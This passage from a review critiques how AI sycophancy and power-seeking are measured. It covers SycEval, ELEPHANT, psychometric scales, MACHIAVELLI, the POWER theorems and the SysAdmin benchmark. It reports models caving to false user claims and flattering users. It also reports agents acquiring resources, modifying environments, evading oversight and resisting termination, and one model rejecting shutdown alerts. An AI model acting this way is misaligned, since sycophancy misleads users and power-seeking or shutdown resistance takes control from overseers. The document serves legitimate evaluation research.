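*SycEval* calls a change from right to wrong regressive and a change from wrong to right progressive, and counts both as sycophancy. The overall rate was 58.19%, with 43.52% progressive and 14.66% regressive. In about three-quarters of the cases counted as sycophancy, the model therefore ended with the right answer. *FIGS* (2026) objects that one label covers both yielding to pressure and correcting a mistake after a valid challenge. A model that switches to the right answer after seeing a fake citation may have done so because of the citation, which would still be yielding to pressure, or it may have rechecked its work. The change of answer looks the same in both cases.

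The overall rate also depends on how much the model knows. Suppose it answers a share $c$ of questions correctly, then abandons a share $r$ of its right answers and a share $p$ of its wrong ones. Its sycophancy rate is

$$c\,r + (1-c)\,p.$$

If two models both abandon 20% of their right answers and 80% of their wrong ones after an objection, but one starts with 40% right and the other with 80%, they change 56% and 32% of their answers overall. Both respond to objections in the same way, so their scores differ only because of accuracy. A model that starts with 40% right, keeps every right answer and corrects every wrong one would score 60%, which is worse than either. A model that never changes an answer would get the best possible score, 0%.

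A tester can avoid much of this by reporting only $r$, the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons after an objection. But models answer different questions correctly at first, so each model's $r$ is still based on a different set of questions.

*PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) separates the outcomes more finely, into eight categories. It tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions, with and without a false claim from a supposed expert. GPT-4 gave the expert's wrong answer on 80% of questions. It abandoned a right answer on 54% of all questions, and on another 17% it only swapped one wrong answer for another. The rate of giving the expert's answer ranged from 4% for GPT-5 to 94% for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model. Because the expert is always wrong, a model that completely ignored its users would do very well on this test.

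### Is there one order of models?

Many conversations have no right answer for a model to abandon. *ELEPHANT* (2025) instead measures what it calls social sycophancy, the excessive preservation of a user's "face", which is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the value people derive from their self-image. A model can preserve face by expressing empathy or agreement, or by being indirect and avoiding conflict.

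*ELEPHANT* found that 11 models preserved the user's face 45 percentage points more often than people who had answered the same kinds of request, both in general advice and in replies to Reddit posts whose writers were clearly in the wrong. This comparison sets the zero of the scale at the human rate, but people who answer strangers online may be harsher than a good adviser should be. *ELEPHANT* also presented moral conflicts from either side and found that the models tended to affirm whichever side the user took, a finding that needs no human baseline.

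*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on *SycEval* and the least on *ELEPHANT*. Gemini is a family of models, so differences between versions could explain part of the reversal. But the benchmarks also record different behaviour, and a model could easily abandon correct answers while being blunt about people's conduct.

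Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviour each one studied by whether the model deferred to the user's position or flattered the user as a person, and whether it did so openly or implicitly. Open agreement with checkable errors appeared in 44 papers, while implicit deference to a user's abilities or character appeared in one. They also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but the experts disagreed about what counts as sycophancy. Most included flattery and unwarranted praise, but there was no such agreement about softened feedback or a deferential tone.

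Syco-bench has four subtests, which record:

- how much a model sides with the user over a friend in an argument
- how much its position moves towards the user's
- how much it favours an idea because the user had it
- how far it plays along with delusional statements.

Models differed substantially on each subtest, but the relationships between subtests were generally weak. Celebi and colleagues put the correlations below 0.3.

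Subtests with a correlation of 0.3 rank models in quite different orders. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two such subtests rank a pair of models the same way about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. All four subtests would agree on about 28% of pairs, compared with 12.5% by chance. A tester who called one model more sycophantic than another only when all four agreed would therefore leave about seven pairs in ten unranked.

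Noise could be masking a stronger relationship between the subtests. If half the variance in each subtest were random error, an observed correlation of 0.3 would correspond to a true one of 0.6. Repeating the subtests would show how much of the variance is error. Syco-bench suggests that the subtests may instead capture relatively independent aspects of sycophancy, or that some may not match the concept well. Until someone rules out these explanations, it is safer to assume several orders, one for each kind of behaviour.

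### Two confounds

Even for one kind of behaviour, the result can depend on how the tester words the objection. *SycEval* found more sycophancy on mathematics questions when the objection came before the model's answer (61.75%) than when it came after (56.52%), and attributed the gap to timing. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, point out that the objections also differ in content. A user who objects before hearing an answer has to propose one, as in "I think the answer is B". In the two weaker forms of the later objection, the user says only that the model seems to be wrong.

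Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition, an objection that both comes after the answer and names an alternative. They tested three small open models on multiple-choice questions, and two of them on the benchmark's own free-answer questions. The table gives the effects, in percentage points, on the share of replies that matched the user's assertion.

| Model and format | Naming an answer | Objecting before instead of after |
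|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free answers | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, free answers | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

When both versions named an answer, early objections made models follow the user less in three of the five cases, the opposite of the published result. Naming is the likely cause, judging by Llama's free answers. Adding a named answer to the late objection raised the follow rate by 49.5 and 47.5 points at the two weaker strengths, where the original names none, but made little difference at the two stronger strengths, where the original already names one. Gupta and colleagues did not retest the commercial models that *SycEval* used, so they do not estimate how much of the published gap comes from naming.

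The other confound is the instruction that tells a model how to format its reply so that a program can grade it. On the same 36 multiple-choice questions, moving this instruction from the objection to the question made Qwen2.5 3B cave 19.0 points more often and Qwen3 4B 7.8 points less often. The gap between the two models moved by 26.8 points, a shift that could change which model caves more often. The instruction's wording also changed slightly in this experiment. In the free-answer test, where the wording stayed the same, moving the instruction reduced caving by 5.1 points for Llama and did not change it for Qwen3.

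A template's effect on the rate differs by model, so a tester cannot remove it by subtracting a constant. The effect can also change the order of models, which an equal increase in every model's rate would not do.

### A psychological scale

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) introduces a questionnaire for conversations without right answers. People read a conversation and rate the chatbot from 1 to 5 on statements such as "Showed excessive flattery."

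The researchers started with 30 statements on nine themes from earlier research and dictionary definitions. After 291 people had used these to rate conversations, the researchers kept eight statements, mainly those that were strongly related to one underlying factor and only weakly to the others. They then put back eight that they considered theoretically important, and a study with another 291 people reduced the 16 to a final eight. These form three factors:

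- Uncritical Agreement, with three statements about supporting the user's views and not disagreeing or questioning assumptions
- Obsequiousness, with three about flattery, eagerness to please and trying to get into the user's good graces
- Excitement, with two about enthusiasm for the conversation.

This selection changed the concept. Several of the dictionaries define sycophancy as insincere praise, but the researchers dropped the statements about sincerity and naturalness because these caused estimation problems and did not relate consistently to the rest. A chatbot can now get a high score for praise that readers consider sincere.

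The evidence for the final scale is good by the usual standards in psychology. In the second study, chatbots told to flatter and agree averaged 4.09, and those told to challenge the user averaged 2.70. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the answers to different statements correlate, was 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. A third study, with 295 people, found that three factors fitted the answers much better than one. It also found a general factor behind all eight statements, which accounted for an estimated 61% of the variance in total scores.

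None of these results establishes an interval scale. The factor analysis treated the answers, numbered 1 to 5, as equally spaced. A high alpha shows that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, which could also be true if the step from 4 to 5 were twice as large as the step from 3 to 4. The researchers would have to test the spacing directly, for example by checking the thresholds between answers, as *Rating the Raters* did for hate speech. The total score also depends on which statements were kept. It is the average of all eight, so Excitement counts for a quarter and each of the other two factors for three-eighths.

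Rehani and colleagues also had GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 apply the scale to 838 conversations. All three clearly separated the flattering chatbots from the challenging ones, and the paper concludes that automated raters can do what human raters do. But the language models put the two kinds of chatbot 1.85 to 2.21 points apart on Excitement, while people put them 0.42 points apart. The people had rated only a small selection of these conversations, which might explain some of the difference. The language models may also have let their overall impression of a chatbot influence every rating.

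### Two bad ends

Two of the eight statements are about disagreeing with the user and questioning the user's assumptions. Agreeing with these statements lowers the sycophancy score, so a chatbot that disputes everything does well on both, whether or not the user is right. The scale runs from contrarian to sycophantic and does not mark an ideal level.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) addresses half of this problem. It defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, so agreeing with a valid claim does not count against a model. The grader rates how valid the user's claim is, then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags a reply that fails to challenge a claim in need of correction, but not one that strongly challenges a valid claim. The 3,298 test messages also have no category for plainly valid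 claims. A model could therefore get a perfect score on the main metric by challenging every user.

It helps to distinguish how deferential a model is from how often it behaves well. The rate at which a model gives way should rise steadily with its deference, but its success rate need not. For an invented example, let deference $\theta$ run from −3 (contrarian) to +3 (sycophantic), and let $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ be the logistic function. Suppose a model responds well with probability $\sigma(1+\theta)$ when the user is right and $\sigma(1-\theta)$ when the user is wrong:

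| Deference | Success when user is right | Success when user is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 12% | 98% | 55% |
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| +3 | 98% | 12% | 55% |

The contrarian and the sycophant have the same average, so no formula can use it to work out how deferential each one is. If the user were wrong in 80% of test cases, the contrarian would succeed 81% of the time and beat the balanced model.

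A tester can preserve information about direction by reporting the two kinds of case separately. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* measures correction selectivity, the ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. A model that improves at both has become better at telling good suggestions from bad, whereas a model that accepts more suggestions of either kind has become more deferential.

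### Unfolding

Psychologists have the same problem when they measure attitudes. Someone may reject the statement "taxes should rise slightly" because they want no rise or because they want a large one. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed unfolding theory for such data in 1950. It places people and statements on one line and assumes that each person prefers the statements closest to their own ideal point. Folding the line at that point gives the person's ranking of the statements, and the analyst tries to recover the original line from these rankings.

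To apply the theory to models, suppose a user presents a flawed business plan and a model has four possible replies, ordered from harshest to most flattering: $p$ dismisses the plan, $q$ states the flaws bluntly, $r$ states them gently and $s$ only praises. A tester could show the model two replies at a time, ask which it would send, and combine the choices into a ranking.

Four replies can be ranked in 24 ways, but unfolding allows at most seven of these rankings for any one placement of the replies on a line. As the ideal point moves from the harsh end to the flattering end, the ranking changes only when the point passes the midpoint between two replies, and four replies form six pairs. With the replies labelled $p$ to $s$ from harshest to most flattering, the ranking starts as $pqrs$, then becomes $qprs$ and $qrps$. The next ranking is either $rqps$ or $qrsp$, depending on the spacing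 of the replies, and the last three are $rqsp$, $rsqp$ and $srqp$. Rankings alone are enough to test the theory, because a model that ranked dismissal ($p$) first and pure praise ($s$) second would contradict it.

They also give some information about distances. A model with the ranking $rqps$ must have an ideal point closer to $r$ than to $q$, but closer to $p$ than to $s$. The midpoint of $q$ and $r$ is therefore further towards the harsh end than the midpoint of $p$ and $s$. If the letters also stand for positions on the line,

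$$\frac{q+r}{2} < \frac{p+s}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad q-p < s-r.$$

The step from dismissal to bluntness is then smaller than the step from gentleness to praise. The ranking $qrsp$ would show the opposite, so if some models gave one ranking and some gave the other, no single line could represent them all.

Unfolding thus gives more than an ordinal scale but less than an interval scale, because it orders some of the gaps without measuring them. A person also has to decide which end of the line to call sycophantic, because reversing the line preserves every distance.

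### The bilogistic model

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues adapt this idea to success rates. In their model, each test item has a range of acceptable levels of a tendency instead of a single ideal point. One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance has the highest expected value, at $15. They put the acceptable range for this item between −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion from −3 to +3. Only extreme recklessness would make someone choose the $500 gamble, but slight caution would be enough to make them take the $10.

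If the range extends from $b_l$ to $b_u$ and the AI system's tendency is $\theta$, the basic formula is a product of two logistic curves:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big).$$

The first factor is small when the system has too little of the tendency, and the second is small when it has too much. The slope $a$ determines how sharply success falls off at the limits. If $b_u$ is infinite, no level of the tendency is too high, and the formula becomes the two-parameter model.

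The plain product gives low probabilities when the range is narrow. With $a = 1$ and a range from −1 to 1, a system exactly in the middle would succeed only 53% of the time. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore make the curves steeper for narrow ranges and rescale the result. If $m$ is half the width of the range, the final formula is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u-\theta)\big)}{\sigma(a'm)^2}, \quad\text{where } a' = a + e^{1/m} - 1.$$

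In the same example, success is now certain in the middle of the range, 57% likely at its limits and 7% likely one unit outside them. The researchers chose this correction to give the curve a convenient shape, and other formulas could do the same.

Rubrics describe each level of a tendency, and GPT-4.1 used them to assign a range to every item. A system's tendency is the value of $\theta$ that makes its pattern of successes and failures most probable. Unlike estimated item difficulties, the ranges do not depend on which AI systems a study includes, because they come from the rubrics.

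### Results for four tendencies

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge. They name sycophancy as another tendency that their measurement model could describe, but they did not measure it. For each of the four tendencies they tested, they wrote roughly 350 easy multiple-choice items and gave them to 12 language models. They used system prompts to request seven levels of the tendency, from −3 to +3, and also gave each model the items without a system prompt.

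The study defines steerability as the correlation between the requested and measured levels of a tendency, and reports it for each model and tendency. It was at least 0.90 in 37 of 48 cases, and eight of the 11 exceptions involved introversion. Nemotron's correlation on introversion was only 0.12. When prompted to show an absolute preference for isolation (−3), the model had a measured level of +2.74, close to the sociable extreme. GPT-4o reached 0.60 on introversion. The thinking version of Qwen3 4B reached 0.30 on introversion and 0.41 on risk aversion. When prompted to be strongly risk-seeking, it had a measured level of +3.64, beyond the cautious end of the scale.

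In another case, o1 was prompted to be extremely prudent about its own knowledge, and its estimated level was −13.68 with a standard error of 393. Its answers put almost no lower limit on the level, much as a perfect score puts no upper limit on a Rasch estimate.

The estimates without a system prompt best describe a model's ordinary behaviour, but some of them fit the data poorly. For risk aversion, the fit statistic was 0.12 or lower for 11 of the 12 models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than assuming the same success rate for every item. An unbiased model could have a low value because it answers nearly everything correctly. But GPT-4o and o1 both had a fit of −0.03 with an estimated level of −1.34, which indicates a clear preference for risk. Those two estimates are unreliable, even though their standard errors are only 0.02.

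The study also tested whether its rubrics help predict performance on other tasks. The researchers took six existing benchmarks, including questions from the LSAT and SAT, and trained a classifier to predict which questions each of 12 models would answer correctly. One version used ratings of how much of each of 18 capabilities a question requires. The other also used the acceptable ranges for introversion, risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism.

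When the classifier was trained on five benchmarks and tested on the sixth, the ranges raised its AUROC by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of the 12 models ($p = 0.0068$). AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so with the ranges it ordered about two more pairs in every hundred correctly. When the training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015 and not statistically significant. Replacing each range with its midpoint reduced AUROC on unseen benchmarks by 0.007 to 0.008. A midpoint of 0 can stand for either a range that accepts any level or one that accepts only strict neutrality.

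These gains are small, but they suggest that the rubrics identify something relevant in ordinary test questions. They are weaker evidence about the scale for AI systems, because the classifier used the ranges assigned to questions, not the models' estimated tendencies.

### What fixes the zero and the unit

The wording of the rubrics and prompts determines both the zero and the unit. Level 0 means no systematic preference, and in the prompts 1 is a "mild" preference, 2 a "strong" one and 3 an "absolute and unconditional" one. The zero is therefore not arbitrary, and if the rubric is sound, it is meaningful to say that one model is risk-averse and another risk-seeking. The unit is the step from one verbal description to the next, and nobody has shown that the step from mild to strong equals the step from strong to absolute.

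A steerability correlation can be high even when the steps between prompts are unequal. For Llama 3.3, the correlation on colour preference was 0.96. The measured levels for the seven prompts, from −3 to +3, were −2.80, −1.39, 0.16, −0.02, 0.22, 1.43 and 2.83. The three middle prompts had almost the same effect, and two of them came out in the wrong order. Each of the other steps was more than one unit. The uneven steps could come from the prompts, the rubric or the model.

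Any renumbering of the levels that keeps their order and leaves zero in place would fit the verbal descriptions equally well. The scale is therefore ordinal with a fixed zero, which is not one of Stevens's types. It supports claims about order and direction, but not claims such as "twice as risk-averse".

### A larger battery

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extends the method to 28 tendencies, including altruism, conformity and agreeableness but not sycophancy. It provides rubrics and 8,376 items with acceptable ranges, but does not estimate the tendencies of any AI system.

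GPT-4o wrote each item to fit a particular range, and GPT-5.1 then assigned a range without seeing the intended one. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of items and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Agreement was worst for ranges that end at zero. The exact match rate was 8.8% for items meant to run from −3 to 0 and 7.7% for 0 to +3, compared with 59.7% for −2 to +3. GPT-5.1 tended to extend ranges past zero, so they allowed a mild bias that the item was meant to penalise. One level separates an unbiased system from a mildly biased one, so the zero is uncertain in practice even though the rubrics define it in words.

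Every intended range also reaches one end of the scale, so a single item penalises bias in only one direction. A test has an ideal level only when it combines items that penalise bias in each direction. The same design would suit sycophancy, with the user wrong in some items and right in others. Someone would first have to write the description of level 0, and the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed disagree on whether softening criticism to spare a user's feelings is sycophantic.

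## Power-seeking scores

An agent can gain one form of power while losing another, for example by spending money on influence. Combining them into a single power-seeking score requires deciding how much influence a given amount of money is worth. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark adds the forms together. A theoretical measure called POWER averages over the goals that power could serve, and the SysAdmin benchmark counts incidents.

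### Adding energy to money

MACHIAVELLI consists of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes, in which an agent reads each scene and picks an action from a list. Annotations give each scene an amount for four forms of power: physical energy (in watts), money, influence on other characters' well-being, and social influence. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, state the formula for an agent that plays $k$ times:

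$$\text{Power} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(E_{\text{watts}} + E_{\text{money}} + E_{\text{well-being}} + E_{\text{influence}}\bigr).$$

Each $E$ is the total of that form over all the scenes in play-through $i$.

The formula has no rate for converting energy into money. Suppose one agent collects 5 units of energy and 2 of money, and another collects 2 of energy and 4 of money. The first agent scores higher, 7 to 6. If we halve the unit of money, both amounts of money double and the second agent leads 10 to 9, although neither agent has gained or lost anything. Well-being and social influence don't even have a customary unit.

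Testers normalise the scores so that an agent picking actions at random gets 100. This removes the units only if they divide before adding. If they add the four forms first and then divide by the random agent's total, they divide every agent's total by the same number, so the ranking still depends on the units. Dividing each form by the random agent's amount first does remove the units, because a new unit of money changes both amounts by the same factor. But the exchange rate between forms then depends on how easily a random agent comes across each, which is a convention too. If the random agent collects 1 unit of energy and 1 of money, the two agents score 7 and 6, as before. If it collects 2 of energy and 1 of money, they score 4.5 and 5, and the ranking reverses.

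The published results suggest that Mujtaba and colleagues added the four forms of power together first. Their language-model agent with an ethical prompt scored 104.20 for well-being, 100.17 for energy, 97.09 for money and 83.82 for social influence. These average 96.3, but its overall score was 99.35, so the four forms did not count equally. This agent beats the random agent on the first two forms and trails it on the other two, so which agent has more power overall depends on the units used for each form. A reinforcement-learning agent trained only to win points scored above 150 on all four forms. It would beat the random agent in any units, provided that it also leads on every form within each game.

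The same study reports that its steering method cut power-seeking by 67.3 points, from 163.67 to 96.4. Each point is one percent of the random agent's total. A different reference agent would change the number of points but not the ratio between the two scores within a single game.

Reducing one form of power may also leave the total high. The study used the true annotations to steer some agents so that each minimised a single form. These agents reduced that form to between 31% and 64% of the random level, but their total power still averaged 89%.

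The sum does worst on the second of the four questions for any metric, the one about the observable relation. Nobody compared whole play-throughs and judged which agent had become more powerful, so the only ordering comes from the sum itself. If judges made such comparisons and consistently treated 3 extra units of energy as making up for 2 fewer units of money, whatever the agent already had, the weights would reflect observed judgments, and the axioms of conjoint measurement could be tested on them. The objects being measured also need careful definition, because the study trained a separate reinforcement-learning agent for each of ten games and reported them as one.

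The validity of the annotations is a separate question. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, used MACHIAVELLI scenes to test a detector of misaligned behaviour and found that the labels depend on annotated consequences that the scene and the options do not reveal. A total built from such labels therefore partly measures the consequences of actions, whether or not the agent was seeking them. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, trained language models to give low ratings to statements about valuing power, with mixed effects on MACHIAVELLI. This could mean that the games measure something else, or that survey answers predict behaviour poorly.

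### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, avoid adding money to energy by treating power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They work with Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward $R(s)$ in each state $s$ it visits. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the highest total discounted reward that the agent can expect when it starts from $s$. If $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, then

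$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr].$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and cannot control that reward. The fraction in front turns the discounted total into an average per step.

For example, suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A dead end has a POWER of ½, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a POWER of ⅔, the average of the better of two draws. POWER is a property of states, not of AI systems, but it can be used to define power-seeking. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads to states with more POWER on average.

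With a fixed distribution and a unit shared by all goals, these numbers form an interval scale. If every reward function changes from $R$ to $\alpha R + \beta$, with $\alpha > 0$, POWER changes from $x$ to $\alpha x + \beta$. The scale is not a ratio scale, because adding 1 to every reward changes no decision but turns ½ and ⅔ into 1½ and 1⅔, so the second state goes from having a third more POWER than the first to having a ninth more.

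But rewards under different goals have no shared unit. Suppose an agent will have one of two goals, with equal probability. From state $s$, it can earn an average reward of 0.9 under one goal and 0.2 under the other. From state $t$, it can earn 0.5 under either. State $s$ has more POWER, by 0.55 to 0.50. Doubling all the rewards for the second goal doesn't change which actions are best, because rescaling a reward function gives an equivalent problem, as the Alignment Forum post *categorical measure theoretic approach to optimal policies* points out. Yet $t$ now has more POWER, by 0.75 to 0.65. Averaging two judges' grades has the same problem when the ratio between their units is unknown.

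Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, confines utilities to the range from 0 to 1. That alone does not make utilities comparable across goals, because one goal's utilities might span the whole range and another's only a tenth of it. Stretching every goal's utilities to fill the range would fix the units by convention, but another convention, such as giving every goal the same standard deviation, might rank the states differently.

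POWER also depends on the choice of distribution. Turner and colleagues point out that any state, even a dead end, has maximal POWER under a distribution that always rewards that state and no other. Even among distributions that favour no particular outcome, the choice can change which situation has more POWER, as in this invented example. In one situation, an agent can choose either of two outcomes. In another, it can choose any of ten, but there is a 20% chance that an accident imposes a fixed outcome instead. If each outcome's value is uniform between 0 and 1, the situation with ten outcomes has more POWER, by 0.83 to 0.67. If each outcome is worth 1 with a probability of 90% and 0 otherwise, the situation with two has more, by 0.99 to 0.98. The order reverses because an agent that likes almost every outcome gains too little from the extra choice to offset the risk of an accident.

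Tarsney proves that this kind of disagreement cannot be avoided in general. If power must be useful for most goals, no ordering of options by power can rank every pair an agent might face. The ordering is more informative when one of the options gives the agent absolute or nearly absolute power.

### What the ordering theorems establish

Some comparisons of power don't require different goals to share a unit of reward. Suppose a left-hand door leads to one room and a right-hand door to two, and the agent will stay in whichever room it chooses. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three rooms, and each represents a different goal. The left-hand door is better for the two goals that give its room the 3, and the right-hand door is better for the other four. Changing the 3 to 300 would not affect the result. The doors are compared within each goal, so each goal can have its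 own unit and zero.

Turner and colleagues prove a general theorem of this type. They take any distribution over reward functions and consider all its permutations, which swap which states get which rewards. Suppose some relabelling of the states turns the options at state $s'$ that are each uniquely best for some goal into a subset of the options at state $s$. Then at least as many permutations give $s$ more POWER as give $s'$ more. The proof exchanges the rewards of the matching states, which turns each permutation that favours $s'$ into a distinct permutation that favours $s$.

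The theorem also applies when the distribution contains only one reward function. It then counts goals without averaging over them, so the lack of a shared unit doesn't matter. If the distribution mixes several goals, the result for each permutation is an average over them, which requires a shared unit.

In a small environment with four places to settle, one of them a dead end, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that avoiding the dead end is optimal for at least three-quarters of the permutations of any reward function. The earlier result gave at least half. The fraction grows with the number of alternatives. In the video game Pac-Man, immediate death may be the best choice for only one reward function in a million.

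These results order only some pairs of states. Turner and colleagues note that the goals for which a dead end has less POWER than state A may differ from those for which state A has less POWER than state B. Each comparison can therefore hold for most goals even if the full ranking does not.

"Most" also has a technical meaning here. The theorems count permutations of one distribution at a time and give them equal weight. *categorical measure theoretic approach to optimal policies* objects that people would ordinarily take "most distributions" to mean most of the whole space of distributions, under some broad and uninformative prior. The post tries two such priors and finds both unsatisfactory because they make the uniform distribution too central. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that developers do not choose rewards at random.

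An action can lead to a state with more POWER and still be suboptimal for most goals. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with a POWER of ¾ and going north-east to a state with ⅔, when rewards are uniformly distributed and the agent cares about the distant future. But going north-east is optimal with a probability of ⅔, because it reaches two of the three places that the northern route reaches, and reaches them sooner. Going north is better only if the third place is the best. An agent that simply pursued its goal would therefore usually take the route with less POWER.

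POWER is unusual on the four questions because its objects are states in a fully specified environment and its ordering properties can be proved from the definition, without an experiment. Anyone can check from the environment whether one state's options contain a copy of another's. If they do, the first state has more POWER under at least half of the permutations that do not tie. How much more depends on the chosen distribution and on the units assigned to the goals.

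### Counting incidents

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models, all since superseded, on routine administration of a Linux system in an isolated container. The benchmark defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task needs, and divides it into five dimensions: self-preservation, increasing autonomy, resource acquisition, environment modification and strategic concealment.

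Each run was a single conversation with ten tasks. The runs covered four conditions: with or without a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, and with or without a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts. Ten runs per condition gave 400 tasks for each model and 2,800 in all. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged 51 of these tasks. Human reviewers checked all 51 and rejected 11 as false alarms. Azarm and colleagues used these reviews to correct every model's rate for judge errors. The counts in this table were calculated from the published rates.

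| Model | Flagged tasks out of 400 | Raw rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 6.0% | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 2.0% | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 1.5% | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 1.3% | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 1.3% | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3 | 0.8% | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0.0% | 0.00% |

GPT-5.2's rate was 2.5 times GPT-5 mini's before correction, going by the rounded percentages, and 5.5 times afterwards. The correction subtracts nearly the same amount from both rates, which hardly changes the gap between them but removes more than half of GPT-5 mini's rate. The published figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.47%. The paper's stated specificity of 0.996 implies 0.4%, which would give corrected rates of 1.61% and 0.35% respectively, a ratio of 4.6.

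One flag more or fewer would have changed the ratio much more. With four flags instead of three, GPT-5 mini's corrected rate would have been 0.53% and the ratio about 2.9, while with two flags they would have been about 0.03% and about 50. The order of the two models is also uncertain. If they had the same true rate and flags were independent, 11 flags would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 3 about 23% of the time. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly differs from the other models.

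The correction preserves the order of the models because it assumes that the judge makes errors equally often on all of them. If six of the 11 false alarms had been for GPT-5.2 and none for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2 would have 2 confirmed flags and GPT-5 mini would have 3, reversing their order. Since people reviewed every flag, reporting each model's confirmed flags would have been better than spreading the errors evenly.

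Counting only confirmed flags would still leave out any power-seeking the judge missed. The reviewers first checked 51 unflagged tasks and found none. At 95% confidence, that result alone is compatible with misses in up to 5.7% of unflagged tasks, or about 157 tasks, compared with 40 confirmed cases. Further checks also found none, which lowers that limit, but the calculation treats all 2,749 unflagged tasks as harmless.

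To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues also told Gemini 2.5 Pro outright to acquire privileges and to persist despite termination signals. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, but their average overall score was 0.093, compared with 0.06 for the same model in the ordinary test. One flagged task in nearly every ten-task run would produce both figures, so the 100% detection rate is not comparable with the rates in the table, which count tasks.

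### What counts as seeking power

At least part of Gemini 2.5 Pro's high score has an innocent explanation. The model could see a list of upcoming tasks, and after finishing one it often started the next without waiting for instructions, guessing from the name what the task involved. In one run it repaired some scripts as asked, then invented a log-analysis task for itself, and the judge gave this the maximum score for environment modification. Azarm and colleagues attribute such cases to hallucination or lack of capability rather than strategy, and say that the score would be lower if they had separated them out. The flags are correct under the benchmark's definition, which concerns behaviour beyond what the task needs. But "did more unrequested work" and "sought more power" are different relations, and Gemini may rank first only for unrequested work.

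Another scoring choice lowered Claude Opus 4.6's power-seeking score. In some runs, the testers sent the model a security alert with a verification code, ordering it to abandon its task. Opus rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts as attempts at manipulation, partly because they arrived as user messages. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for signed credentials. The paper lists resisting shutdown or oversight as its first indicator of power-seeking, but it scores these refusals separately, as resistance to goal modification. If they had counted as power-seeking, Opus would have come first by a wide margin. Leaving them out is defensible, since a careful administrator might also distrust such a message.

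The models' order also differs across the five dimensions. GPT-5 mini scored higher on average than GPT-5.2 on resource acquisition (0.037 against 0.008) and self-preservation, but lower on the other three. Which of the two ranks higher overall therefore depends on how the dimensions are weighted.

Grok 4 Fast, which received no flags, shows how a low score can come from lack of persistence. When a task proved difficult, it usually moved on after four or five turns. It completed 31% to 43% of its tasks, depending on the condition, compared with 75% to 81% for Opus. Across all the models, the judge flagged 1.0% of tasks that took five turns or fewer and 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20. A model that stops early seldom reaches the point where others misbehave. Short attempts may not fully explain Grok's score, since a 1.0% rate would still produce about four flags in 400 tasks. Comparing models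 only on tasks of equal length would not settle this, because a task's length depends partly on when the model stops trying.

SysAdmin defines the objects it measures well, since it specifies the models, prompts and conditions, although it leaves each model at its provider's default level of reasoning. Like MASK's counts of lies, the number of flagged tasks supports a general ranking only if the models keep the same order on other tasks, and their order already changes across SysAdmin's five dimensions.

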